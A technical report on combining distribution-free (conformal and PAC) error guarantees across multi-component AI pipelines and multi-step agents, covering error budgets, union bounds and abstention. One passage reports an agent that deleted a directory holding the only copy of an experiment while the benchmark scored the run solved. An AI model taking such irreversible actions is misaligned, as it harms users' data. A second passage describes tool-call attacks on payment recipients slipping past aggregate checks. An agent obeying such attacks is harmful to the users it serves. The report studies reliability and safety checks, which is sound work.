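# Combining distribution-free guarantees across multi-component and multi-step AI systems

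## What a distribution-free guarantee promises for one component

A distribution-free guarantee bounds how often a predictive model errs, without assuming anything about the shape of the data's distribution. The best-known way to obtain one is conformal prediction, a statistical method that Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began to develop in the late 1990s. It replaces a model's single best guess with a set of candidate answers large enough to contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A closely related method from learning theory is called PAC, for "probably approximately correct". Both methods work with any model, including neural networks that nobody can analyse directly, and their guarantees hold for a finite amount of data.

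Researchers who want AI with quantitative safety guarantees need distribution-free bounds for whole systems, such as a retriever that feeds a language model or an agent that takes forty actions in a row. Most available bounds cover a single model. *TRAQ* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2023) bounds the errors of a question-answering pipeline, but the closest work it cites covers only the language model that writes the answer, not the retriever that finds the passages the model reads. The usefulness of a single-model bound inside a system depends on exactly what it guarantees, which is less than the phrase "90% coverage" suggests.

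### Split conformal prediction

In this report, a component is one model in a system, with its own inputs, outputs and errors. Its developers hold back n labelled examples from training as a calibration set. Split conformal prediction, the most widely used version of conformal prediction, then takes four steps, which *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) sets out as follows.

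1. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number for how badly the candidate answer y fits the model's prediction on input x. Higher is worse. For a classifier, one minus the probability that the model gives to y will do.
2. Compute the score of the true answer on each of the n calibration examples.
3. Sort those scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold q̂. Here α is the error rate the user will accept, and the brackets mean rounding up.
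4. For a new input x, output the prediction set: every y with s(x, y) ≤ q̂.

Coverage is the probability that the prediction set contains the true answer, and a miss occurs when it does not. The theorem guarantees coverage of at least 1−α. If the scores have no ties, coverage is also at most 1−α+1/(n+1), so with n = 500 calibration examples, a 90% target gives coverage between 90% and 90.2%.

For example, suppose a classifier labels animal photographs, the user accepts α = 0.2, and the calibration set holds nine photographs whose true labels score 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.25, 0.31, 0.44, 0.62 and 0.90. The threshold is the ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8th smallest score, which is 0.62. On a new photograph, the model gives fox a probability of 0.50, dog 0.42 and cat 0.08. Their scores are 0.50, 0.58 and 0.92, so the prediction set contains fox and dog, the two labels that score no higher than 0.62.

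The proof requires only that the calibration examples and the new example be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from a single distribution (i.i.d. data) are exchangeable. So are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though each card depends on the others.

Under exchangeability, the score of the new photograph's true label is equally likely to take any of the ten ranks when placed among the nine calibration scores. The prediction set contains the true label exactly when at most seven calibration scores lie below the new score, which means the new score is among the eight smallest of the ten. The probability of that is 8/10. In general, the new score falls at or below the k-th smallest calibration score with probability k/(n+1), and choosing k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ makes this at least 1−α (ties need a little more care). The argument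 doesn't depend on the model's accuracy, so a bad model gets the same coverage as a good one, but its prediction sets are too large to be useful.

The n+1 follows from the same argument. With ten calibration photographs, the plain 80% quantile would be the eighth smallest score, and coverage would be 8/11, or 73%. Under the rule, the threshold is the ninth smallest score, and coverage is 9/11, or 82%. With too few examples, the threshold becomes infinite and the prediction set contains every label. This happens with eight examples and α = 0.1, because the threshold would have to be the ninth smallest of eight scores.

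Using the calibration set to choose a model can break exchangeability, even when nothing is wrong with the data. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) includes an exercise in which a user has two trained models, keeps the one with the lower error on the calibration set, and computes the threshold from that same set. The guarantee no longer holds, because the choice favours whichever model happened to do well on the calibration examples. The new example played no part in the choice, so its score is no longer equally likely to take any rank among theirs. A developer who tries several prompts on one calibration set and keeps the best has the same problem, and needs separate data for the choice.

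### The average and the model in hand

The rank argument gives a marginal guarantee, meaning that the bound averages over the draws of both the calibration set and the new example. But a deployed component has one calibration set and one threshold, and the coverage of that threshold is a fixed, unknown number that may be above or below 1−α.

For i.i.d. data and continuous scores, the exact distribution of this number is known. If each score is replaced by its percentile in the true score distribution, the calibration scores become n uniform draws between 0 and 1. The coverage of the calibrated model is then the k-th smallest draw, which follows a Beta(k, n+1−k) distribution. In the example with nine photographs, this is Beta(8, 2). Its mean is the guaranteed 80%, but its standard deviation is 12 percentage points, and about 7% of such calibration sets would give coverage below 60%.

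With n = 1,000 and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 901st smallest score and realised coverage follows Beta(901, 100), with a mean of 90.01% and a standard deviation of 0.95 percentage points. Angelopoulos and Bates conclude that about 1,000 calibration examples suffice for most purposes, since coverage is then typically between 88% and 92%. However, *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the marginal guarantee fixes only the mean of this distribution. The frequency of bad calibration sets depends on the lower tail. About 48% of calibration sets leave the component below its nominal 90% coverage, though only about 2% leave it below 88%.

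A PAC guarantee bounds the error rate of the component in hand. It has two parameters, ε and δ: with probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the calibration set, the calibrated model misses on at most a fraction ε of new inputs. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gave this definition for conformal methods and proved that split conformal prediction meets it for suitable ε and δ without any change to the algorithm. Park, Matni and colleagues (2020), in *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction*, made a practical recipe of it. Find the largest k for which

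Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ (n choose i) εⁱ (1−ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ < δ,

and set the threshold so that exactly k calibration examples miss. The sum is the probability that a predictor with a true error rate of ε would show k or fewer misses in n tries. If that probability is below δ, a threshold bad enough to violate the bound would rarely look this good on the calibration set.

For n = 1,000, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the recipe allows 84 calibration misses, so the threshold moves from the 901st smallest score to the 916th. Average coverage rises only to about 91.5%, and the prediction sets grow slightly. Vovk also gives a simpler formula, which runs the ordinary method at level ε − √(−ln δ / 2n) instead of using the exact binomial sum, but it raises the threshold further, to the 940th score. The difference is larger when data are scarce. For the same ε and δ, the binomial recipe needs at least 29 calibration examples to give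 a finite threshold, while the simpler formula needs 170.

Exchangeability is enough for the marginal guarantee, but the PAC version requires i.i.d. data because it relies on the calibration quantiles being close to the true ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues show what can happen otherwise by constructing a deliberately contrived score for full conformal prediction, an older variant that refits the model for each candidate answer instead of holding data back. Coverage is at least 1−α on average, yet for roughly a fraction α of training sets the predictor covers nothing. A marginal guarantee of 90% can therefore hold when nine in ten predictors are nearly perfect and the tenth always misses. Split conformal prediction on i.i.d. data rules this out, which is one good reason to prefer it in a system.

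### Losses other than misses

Many errors are a matter of degree. An image model that outlines a tumour, for example, can leave out 2% of it or half of it. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method of the same name that bounds the expected value of a graded loss, rather than the probability of an all-or-nothing miss.

The component's output now depends on a setting λ, and larger λ means more cautious output, such as a more generous outline. Write Lᵢ(λ) for the loss on example i. It must never increase as λ grows, must never exceed some bound B, and must be at most α at the most cautious setting. (There is also a technical continuity condition.) If R̂(λ) is the average loss on the calibration set, the method picks the smallest λ for which

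(n/(n+1)) R̂(λ) + B/(n+1) ≤ α,

and for exchangeable examples the expected loss on a new one is then at most α.

The proof is another form of the rank argument. An analyst who could see all n+1 losses, including the new one, would pick the smallest λ that brings their average down to α. By exchangeability, the new example's expected loss at that λ equals the expected average, so it is at most α. The real procedure cannot see the new loss, so it assumes the maximum, B. Its λ is therefore at least as large as the analyst's, and since loss never increases with λ, its expected loss is also at most α. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the method reduces to split conformal prediction. With n = 1,000 and α = 0.1, the formula allows an average calibration loss of 0.0991, or 99 misses, which again gives the 901st score.

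Angelopoulos and colleagues tested it on images of gut polyps, with 1,000 for calibration, 781 for testing, and a target of missing at most 10% of polyp pixels on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the mean was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so the bound held with little slack. With that spread, many individual splits presumably exceeded 10%, which the guarantee allows because it too is marginal. Learn then Test, a procedure Angelopoulos and Bates describe, gives a PAC-type bound on a general loss. It treats each setting on a grid as a hypothesis to test and keeps the settings that pass.

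Without the condition that loss never rises with caution, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B whatever the target. The error rate among the answers a model gives when it may abstain is a very common loss that violates this condition, because raising the confidence threshold can remove correct answers and leave the wrong ones. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, extends the theory to such cases. The bound becomes α + β, where β measures how far the average loss can worsen when one example is removed from the data used to set the threshold. For losses that never rise with caution, β is zero. For an abstaining classifier, it is at most 2·max(α, 1−α)·E[K]/(n+1), where K is the largest number of places the threshold moves in the confidence ranking when one example is removed. Angelopoulos suggests estimating E[K] by resampling the data, which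 is sensible, but a bound with an estimated term is no longer fully proven.

### Individual inputs, changed data, other components

None of these guarantees applies to each input individually. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. Prediction sets that always cover the answer in group A and never in group B still satisfy a 90% coverage guarantee.

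No method removes this problem in general. Suppose a procedure guaranteed 1−α coverage at every individual input, for every possible distribution, and that inputs vary continuously, so no exact input recurs. Take any input x and any answer y, right or wrong, and alter the distribution so that an example is exactly (x, y) with a tiny probability η. Under the altered distribution, y is the correct answer at x, so the procedure must include y in its prediction set there with probability at least 1−α. But a sample of n examples contains the added point with probability at most nη, which can be made arbitrarily small, so the procedure's output is almost always the same under both distributions. It must therefore include y with probability at least 1−α under the original distribution too. This applies to every y, so for numerical predictions the prediction set has infinite length with probability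 at least 1−α. A procedure that ignored the data could give the same guarantee by returning every possible answer with probability 1−α and an empty set otherwise.

When groups are fixed in advance, calibrating separately within each one gives every group its own marginal guarantee but leaves less calibration data for each. A group with 100 of the 1,000 calibration examples has a standard deviation in realised coverage of about three percentage points instead of one. The limitation of an overall marginal guarantee matters more in a system than for a model on its own, because other components often decide which inputs a component receives. For example, a router that passes only the hard questions to a second model may be sending it the inputs in group B.

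The guarantees also stop holding when the data distribution changes after calibration. Park and colleagues explicitly assume that test data come from the training distribution. The University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 13* (2024), from a course on trustworthy machine learning, describes a correction for some kinds of change. It uses importance weights, which measure how many times likelier each example is under the new distribution than under the old. If the weights are known and bounded, one keeps each calibration example with a probability proportional to its weight, and the kept examples follow the new distribution. Usually the weights are unknown, so one instead finds an interval for each weight and chooses a threshold that holds for the worst values inside the intervals. When only the label frequencies have changed, these intervals can be computed from the data, and the failure probability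 rises from δ to 2δ. When the inputs have changed, the intervals come from heuristics, and the guarantee is only as reliable as those heuristics. An agent adds to the problem because its own actions change the inputs it receives next.

Finally, a guarantee for one component carries no information about a second. Suppose two components each miss on 10% of inputs. Both are right on 90% of inputs if they miss on the same ones, but on only 80% if their misses never overlap. Each component's own calibration scores can be identical in the two cases.

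## Choosing what the system-level guarantee is about

The user of a system with two components may not care whether both are right. A system can recover from one component's error, and it can also give a wrong answer when every prediction set contained the truth. "The system is right 90% of the time" can refer to at least four events:

1. Every component's prediction set contains its true answer.
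2. The final answer is right.
3. The system releases no wrong answer, because it abstains or asks a person when in doubt.
4. The task succeeds, so that the flight is booked or the program works.

An invented example shows how far these can differ. A retriever selects passages, a language model (the reader) answers a question from them, and each outputs a prediction set. The system shows the answer if the reader's set contains only one, and otherwise passes the question to a person. The table gives the results for 100 questions.

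| Questions | Retriever's set | Reader's set | Reader's top answer | Passed to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78 | contains truth | contains truth | right | 18 |
| 7 | contains truth | contains truth | wrong | 7 |
| 5 | contains truth | misses | wrong | 3 |
| 6 | misses | contains truth | right | 2 |
| 4 | misses | misses | wrong | 2 |

Both sets contain the truth on 85 questions, and the reader's top answer is right on 84. The system shows a wrong answer on 4 questions and no wrong answer on the other 96. It shows 68 answers, so 5.9% of the answers a user sees are wrong. That rate is harder to bound than the 4%, because withholding more answers can raise it. The 4% is easy to reduce, since a system that shows no answers has a rate of zero.

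*PASC* (Kotte, 2026), a method for calibrating language-processing pipelines, and *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) both aim to guarantee that every component's set contains its true answer. Li notes that nobody can check this while the system runs, because it depends on the true answers. Operators can see how often the system asks for help, but this differs from how often a set misses its true answer. In the example, the system asks for help 32% of the time, and at least one set misses on 15% of questions.

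The event a theorem covers can differ from the event an experiment measures, as appears to happen in Kotte's paper. The theorem concerns scores computed on the true answer at each stage, but the scores listed for the experiments use the model's own top prediction, such as one minus the probability of the predicted tag. A threshold on those scores bounds how often the pipeline is confident enough to accept its own output, but not how often that output is right. Under those definitions, the reported 96.4% end-to-end coverage is an acceptance rate.

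A guarantee of task success requires assumptions about everything outside the calibrated model. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) introduced KnowNo, a robot planner that asks a person for help when its prediction set leaves the next action unclear. Its guarantee of task completion assumes that the text given to the language model describes the relevant objects, that the robot can carry out the chosen actions, and that the person helps faithfully. The results in the table also depend on the quality of human help. If people answer all 32 questions correctly, the user gets 96 right answers out of 100. If people answer 90% of them correctly, the user gets about 93.

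### Repaired errors and unnoticed harm

Agents often repair their own mistakes. *My FAULT* (2026) describes a 19-step run in which an agent had to put a hot tomato on a side table. Three attempts to heat the tomato came too early and did nothing. The agent then proceeded as if the tomato were hot. It examined the tomato at step 15, found it cold, then heated and delivered it. The task succeeded, even though the run fails any standard that requires every step to be right.

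Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, labelled 1,403 errors in 1,259 agent runs. The agents repaired 54.8% of their errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks. They completed 60.0% of tasks when they repaired every error, 18.0% when they repaired some, and 20.6% when they repaired none. Easier tasks probably account for part of that difference. A bound on the chance of any step error would count every repaired run as a failure, even if the agent completed the task.

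A bound on step errors is not simply a cautious bound on task failure, because a task can also fail without one decisive mistake. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. Agents solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a first mistake. But in about 43% of failed runs, the failure built up gradually, with no single decisive mistake.

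Task success can also leave out things the user cares about. One agent in that study ran out of disk space and deleted a large directory that held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark scored the run as solved. A developer who wants to rule this out must define success to exclude such harm before calibrating.

### Any-part and all-parts failure

Suppose the developer has settled on what counts as a failure of each component. The system's failure rate then depends on how the components fit together. A chain fails if any part fails. A redundant system, such as two smoke alarms in one room, fails only if all parts fail. Let two components fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and let q be their overlap, the probability that both fail on the same input. Then

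Pr(chain fails) = p₁ + p₂ − q, and Pr(redundant system fails) = q.

Each percentage point of overlap therefore lowers the chain's failure rate by a point and raises the redundant system's by a point. In Li's example, each component fails on 5% of inputs. If the failures are independent, the chain fails on 9.75% of inputs and the redundant system on 0.25%. With a correlation of about 0.3, each component still fails on 5% of inputs, but the chain fails on 8.33% and the redundant system on 1.67%, nearly seven times the rate under independence.

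Li proves that this holds for any number of components if their failures are "associated", meaning that any two quantities that never decrease when more components fail have non-negative covariance. Positive correlation between every pair is not enough. Li constructs three components that each fail on half of inputs, with a correlation of 0.08 between every pair of failures. Their chain fails on 96% of inputs, compared with 87.5% if the failures were independent.

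AI safety researchers often rely on "defence in depth", which means stacking several protections in the hope that at least one will hold. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that stacking would add no protection if all the protections had the same failure modes.

When several models answer the same question, the rule for combining their answers determines when the system fails. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, so a system that failed only when all its models failed would be wrong on 1.6%. Building that system would require a way to recognise the right answer among the 15. A majority vote was right on only 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

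Voting can still help when components fail on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) tested 48 agent-written versions of one program on a million inputs. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Even so, the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a majority vote among three.

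Many systems combine both structures. If a checker reviews every step of a chain, a bad step gets through only when the step and its check both fail. The developer therefore wants checkers that rarely fail together with the steps they review, but it does no harm if the steps fail together with one another.

### Why success rates do not simply multiply

People often estimate a chain's success rate by multiplying the success rates of its parts, which is correct if the parts are independent. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses a coin to show that this estimate can be too high or too low. Suppose an agent takes two steps, which both succeed if a fair coin lands heads and both fail if it lands tails. The agent gives each step a confidence of 1/2, which is perfectly calibrated because each step succeeds half the time. The product of the confidences is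 1/4, but the agent completes both steps with probability 1/2.

Now suppose step 1 succeeds on heads and step 2 succeeds on tails. Each confidence is still perfectly calibrated and the product is still 1/4, but the agent never completes both steps. Checking each step separately would not reveal the difference between the two agents.

In general, two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ both succeed with probability between max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) and min(p₁, p₂). The range widens with more steps. For ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time, multiplying the rates gives 60%, but the probability that all ten succeed can be anywhere from 50% to 95%. Multiplication is exact only if each factor is the probability that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps did.

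### Two meanings of a successful step

The coin example assumes that each step has a local goal, such as opening the right file, and a label that records whether the step achieved that goal. An annotator can usually judge this from the run. But when an agent can retry steps or repair mistakes, the local labels do not determine the outcome of the run. In the tomato run, the task succeeds even though several local labels are negative.

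Lin and colleagues describe an alternative in which a step counts as successful if the task can still succeed after it. The run then succeeds exactly when every label is positive. In the example where the two steps need opposite sides of the coin, step 1 achieves its local goal on heads, but the task can no longer succeed. Its label is now negative on heads as well as tails, so its calibrated confidence is 0 and the product is correct.

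Lin and colleagues conclude that the alternative labels remove the failure to compose, which is true of the labels but not of the product of the confidences. When both steps succeed on heads, each label is positive half the time, so a confidence of 1/2 for each step is still calibrated and the product is still 1/4, although the true chance of success is 1/2. Multiplying counts the same risk twice because the labels are nested. If success is possible after step 2, it was also possible after step 1, so the last label already gives the outcome. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, advise against multiplying forward-looking scores for a similar reason. In their tests, the score of the last step alone was better at picking out correct solutions.

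These labels are also hard to obtain, because nobody can observe during a run whether a successful continuation exists, and estimating this is as hard as predicting the run's outcome. Researchers can estimate it afterwards by restarting from a given step. Zhang and colleagues had a model complete each mathematical solution eight times from each step, and counted the step as correct if any completion reached the right answer. *SCAN* (2025) points out that such labels measure what the completing model can still achieve, not whether the step is correct. If the model succeeds from a correct step only 10% of the time, all eight attempts fail with probability 43%, and the step is labelled incorrect. A strong model can also reach the right answer from a wrong step, which is then labelled correct.

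Zhang and colleagues trained one model on 860,000 examples labelled by completions and another on 264,000 labelled by people. On a test of finding the first wrong step in a solution, the model trained on completion labels scored 40.1 out of 100 and the model trained on human labels scored 56.5. Restarting is also impossible for many agents, because some of their actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

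### The data each choice requires

A guarantee that every component's set contains the correct answer requires labels for the intermediate answers. Kotte's pipeline finds names in a text, links each name to an entry in a knowledge base and assigns it a type, so each calibration example needs the correct answer at all three stages. Calibrating the components jointly also requires all their scores on the same examples. Li considers systems where these are unavailable, for instance because the components come from different vendors.

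For agents, labels for intermediate steps are expensive and somewhat uncertain. Rahman and colleagues had two annotators look for the first mistake in each run. Their agreement on its location had a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Language models could not replace the annotators, since the best of six models, all since superseded, found the exact step in fewer than a third of the failed software and computer-use runs. Errors in such labels carry over to any guarantee about steps.

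End-to-end labels, which record only whether the final answer was right or the task succeeded, are usually cheaper to collect. The developer can treat the whole system as one component and calibrate a single score for its final output. But the labels do not show which component to fix, and the guarantee is only as reliable as the test that produces them. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions, some in runs that the benchmarks had scored as solved. Three-quarters of the actions were irreversible, and a keyword scan missed 77% of them.

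A bare pass/fail record is the least informative. With enough independent runs, the developer can use it to bound the current system's failure rate, by the same binomial argument that underlies PAC guarantees. The developer can't use it to choose a new threshold, because it has no scores to show what would have happened under a different one. If each component's record comes from different inputs, the overlap q is also unknown. The developer can still bound a chain's failure rate by adding the components' error rates, since p₁ + p₂ − q is never more than p₁ + p₂.

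## Splitting an error budget across components

A developer usually starts from an error rate for the whole system and works back to a threshold for each component. The system's error budget α is the largest error probability the developer will accept, and α_k is component k's share of it. In a chain, which fails if any component fails, the shares only need to add up to α. This works for any number of components, however their errors depend on each other, but in a long chain, each component's share is very small.

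### The union bound

The rule follows from the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Suppose component k misses with probability p_k, which is no more than its share α_k, and let N be the number of components that miss on a random input. If the chain fails, N is at least 1, and otherwise N is 0. The probability of failure is therefore at most the average of N, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages:

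Pr(chain fails) ≤ E[N] = p₁ + … + p_K ≤ α₁ + … + α_K.

The proof does not assume that the components' misses are independent. If three components miss on the same input, N is three, but the chain fails only once. The sum of the components' miss rates therefore exceeds the chain's true failure rate by the average number of misses per input beyond the first. The bound is exact if and only if no two components ever miss on the same input.

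The table gives the chain's failure rate under three kinds of dependence.

| Components | Error rate of each | Misses never coincide | Misses are independent | Misses always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 30% | 27.1% | 10% |
| 10 | 5% | 50% | 40.1% | 5% |
| 40 | 1% | 40% | 33.1% | 1% |

If three components each miss 10% of the time, their joint coverage is at least 70%. It is 72.9% if they miss independently and 90%, the maximum, if they always miss together. With twenty components that each miss 5% of the time, the miss rates sum to 100%, so the lower bound on joint coverage is 0% and therefore useless.

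For small error budgets, the union bound gives each component only a slightly smaller share than independence would allow. If a developer splits a 10% budget equally among three components, each gets 3.33% under the union bound, compared with 3.45% if their misses were known to be independent. Even for a very long chain, independence would raise each share by only about 5% of its size. When misses coincide, the union bound makes the shares smaller than necessary, but setting larger ones requires measuring the overlap.

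The same argument applies to steps in time. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) uses it to steer a car among pedestrians. The system forecasts where the pedestrians will be at each of T future steps and draws a region around each forecast, calibrated to an error rate of α/T. By the union bound, all T regions contain the true positions with probability at least 1−α, so a car that stays clear of every region avoids a collision with at least that probability. The proof assumes that the car's movements do not change how the pedestrians walk.

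### When multiplying gives a valid bound

If K components each have coverage 1−α, their joint coverage can be higher or lower than (1−α)^K, as the coin example showed. Even knowing how often each pair of components fails together is not enough to determine joint coverage. Li's three-component chain fails on 96% of inputs, while another with the same component error rates and pairwise correlations fails on only 73%.

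The product becomes a lower bound on joint coverage under a stronger condition, which Li calls a survival-conditional guarantee. Among inputs on which every earlier prediction set contained the truth, component k must miss with probability at most α_k. Joint coverage equals the product of these conditional success rates, each of which is at least 1−α_k, so it is at least (1−α₁)(1−α₂)…(1−α_K).

Ordinary calibration controls a component's miss rate averaged over all inputs, including those on which an earlier component has already missed, so it does not control the rate on the remaining inputs. Suppose three components each miss on ten of 100 inputs, never on the same one. The second component misses on 10 of the 90 inputs that the first handles correctly, or 11.1%, and the third misses on 10 of the remaining 80, or 12.5%. Multiplying the conditional success rates gives 0.9 × 0.889 × 0.875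 = 0.70, which matches the 70 inputs on which no component misses.

A developer could get the stronger guarantee by calibrating the components in order, using fresh examples for each and keeping only those that every earlier component's prediction set covered. With three shares of 3.33%, this raises the guaranteed joint coverage only from 90% to 90.3%, which rarely justifies the extra data.

### Adding PAC guarantees

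Marginal guarantees for the components add up to a marginal guarantee for the system. Bounding the error rate of the particular system that was calibrated requires PAC guarantees, for which both the error rates and the failure probabilities add. Suppose that, with probability at least 1−δ_k over the draw of its calibration set, component k has an error rate of at most ε_k. By a union bound over the calibration draws, the probability that any of the K error-rate bounds fails is at most δ₁ + … + δ_K. When they all hold, a union bound over the inputs shows that the chain's error rate is at most ε₁ + … + ε_K. Neither step needs independence, so the components can share one calibration set.

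Splitting δ across components requires much less additional calibration data than splitting ε, because the data requirement grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. At δ = 5%, cutting ε from 10% to a third of that raises the smallest usable calibration set from 29 examples to 89. Then cutting δ to a third of its value raises it only to 121.

*Towards PAC Multi-Object Detection and Tracking* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2022) combines guarantees in this way for an object detector with three components. The first proposes regions of an image, the second decides whether a region holds an object of a given class, and the third locates the object precisely. The paper's theorem counts the region proposer's error twice, once for each component that depends on it. The components' error limits are 3%, 1% and 6%, so the theorem gives a bound of 13%. Counting the proposer's error once is enough, because the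 detector has already failed when a region is missed, and this lowers the bound to 10%.

The detector's measured error rate was 9.7%. Li and colleagues compare this with a target of 20%, which makes the method look far more conservative than it was, because the measured rate is almost as high as the listed limits allow. The PAC proof assumes that calibration examples are independent, but the proposer's 6,565 examples came from 2,476 images, and objects in the same image are probably not independent.

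### The calibration data each share needs

A small share needs many calibration examples before any finite threshold exists, because the threshold's rank, ⌈(n+1)(1−α_k)⌉, is at most n only if α_k ≥ 1/(n+1). *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), on steering a robot that balances on a ball, states the same condition. In terms of data,

n ≥ 1/α_k − 1, or n ≥ K/α − 1 for an equal split.

The table shows the smallest calibration set that gives each component a finite threshold. The last column is for PAC guarantees that hold for all components at once with 95% confidence.

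| Components or steps | System budget | Share of each | Examples, marginal | Examples, PAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 3 | 10% | 3.33% | 29 | 121 |
| 10 | 5% | 0.5% | 199 | 1,058 |
| 40 | 5% | 0.125% | 799 | 5,345 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 0.005% | 19,999 | 198,065 |

For an agent that takes 1,000 steps, each step's threshold therefore needs 19,999 examples. The same 19,999 runs can serve every threshold, but each run needs a correct label at all 1,000 steps, for a total of almost 20 million labels.

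These are bare minimums. With exactly 19,999 examples, the threshold is the largest score in the calibration set, so a single wrong label can determine it. People mislabel far more than 0.005% of examples, so the threshold would mostly reflect their mistakes. The realised error rate also varies widely at this sample size. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the variance of coverage as α(1−α)/(n+2) for continuous scores, up to rounding. At α = 0.005%, a developer would need about 2.2 million examples to match the relative precision that 1,000 examples give at α = 10%. A developer who would need this much data would do better to calibrate whole runs than single steps.

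### Larger sets and forced abstention

Even with unlimited data, a smaller share of the error budget moves the threshold further into the tail of the scores and enlarges the prediction sets. How much they grow depends on the shape of the tail. If a forecaster's errors are normally distributed, a 5% error budget for a single step requires an interval of ±1.96 standard deviations, and a thousandth of that budget requires ±4.06, about twice the width. But if the probability of an error larger than r falls only as 1/r², the same cut in the budget makes the interval about 32 times as wide. Lindemann and colleagues warn that a car that plans its whole route at the start may find no safe route, mainly because forecasts for distant times are inaccurate and need large regions.

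For a classifier, a larger prediction set contains more candidate answers, so a system that acts only when one candidate remains must ask for help or abstain more often. The effect is small if the components are much more accurate than their shares of the error budget require. In Li's two-stage pipeline for detecting network attacks, each stage had a share of 5%, and fewer than 0.1% of prediction sets held more than one label.

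When a component's ordinary error rate exceeds its target, no method can avoid abstention. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a lower bound on how much is needed. Let μ be the component's average loss when it always answers, where 1 is the worst loss, and let p be the fraction of inputs it answers. Suppose the average loss among its answers may be at most α. The answered inputs contribute at most αp to μ, and the withheld ones at most 1−p, so μ ≤ αp + (1−p). Rearranging,

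fraction withheld ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

In one of Kotte's examples, a model with 72 billion parameters extracts names from news text with an average loss of 24%. To reach a 10% target, it must abstain on at least 15.6% of inputs. A model with 3 billion parameters and an average loss of 42% must abstain on at least 35.6% for the same target. A better model can lower these minimum abstention rates, but a better calibration method cannot.

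Error rates add across such components when they are measured as the fraction of all inputs answered wrongly. Loss rates among answers do not add when each component answers a different set of inputs. If a component may answer at most a fraction α_k of all inputs wrongly, the same argument shows that it must withhold answers on at least a fraction μ − α_k. For example, a component that would be wrong on 24% of inputs if it answered them all, and that gets a third of a 10% budget, must withhold answers on at least 20.7%. If three such components see every input and the system answers only when all three do, then even with ideal components the system gives no answer on between 20.7% and 62% of inputs, depending on how much their abstentions overlap.

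Real components do worse, because the bound assumes a confidence score that ranks every error below every correct answer. Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target loss, with targets from 5% to 20%. The models had 3 to 72 billion parameters, and the tasks were extracting names, filling in structured records, answering questions and classifying. For each combination, Kotte looked for a threshold on the confidence score above which the average loss was provably within the target, with 90% confidence. Using the best of three statistical bounds, Kotte found one for 80 combinations, or 11%. Of those 80, 72 were among the 88 combinations in which the loss varied little.

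The best bound succeeded more often with looser targets. At a 40% target, it succeeded for 28% of the settings for name extraction, 13% for question answering and 19% for classification. But a target that loose is useless in a three-component chain, because three shares of 40% add up to 120%. A three-component chain with a total budget of 10% needs shares stricter than any target Kotte tried.

### Choosing the split

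The union bound gives the same guarantee for every split that adds up to α, so a developer can choose the one that makes the system most useful. Suppose a retriever's set holds 20 passages at a 5% error rate and 22 at 2%, while a reader's set holds six answers at 5% and two at 8%. Moving three percentage points from the retriever to the reader adds two passages and removes four answers. TRAQ tunes its split between retriever and reader for this reason.

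Some components need their own strict limit because their errors do more harm. An agent's tool call has several fields, and an attacker may need to change only one, such as the recipient of a payment. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) reports a test in which a single 10% budget covered all fields. The overall violation rate was only 2.9%, yet the system let through every attacked target field. When each kind of field had a separate limit, the system let through none of them.

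When nothing distinguishes the components, an equal split is a reasonable default. Li proves that it maximises the product floor under the survival-conditional guarantee, but the advantage is tiny. A 5%/5% split guarantees 90.25% joint coverage, and a 7%/3% split guarantees 90.21%. In Li's experiments with a 10% budget, equal splits gave 92.3% coverage, and the two 7%/3% splits gave 92.3% and 91.8%. The stages in those experiments were similarly difficult, so the results are weak evidence about a chain with one hard component.

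Tuning the split, like choosing a model, requires data that are not used to set the final thresholds. Otherwise, tuning tends to select shares whose thresholds happened to be low on the calibration examples. For a single component, *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023) recommends holding back a third set of examples to choose the error level. A split fixed in advance, such as one based on the models' known prices, needs no extra data.

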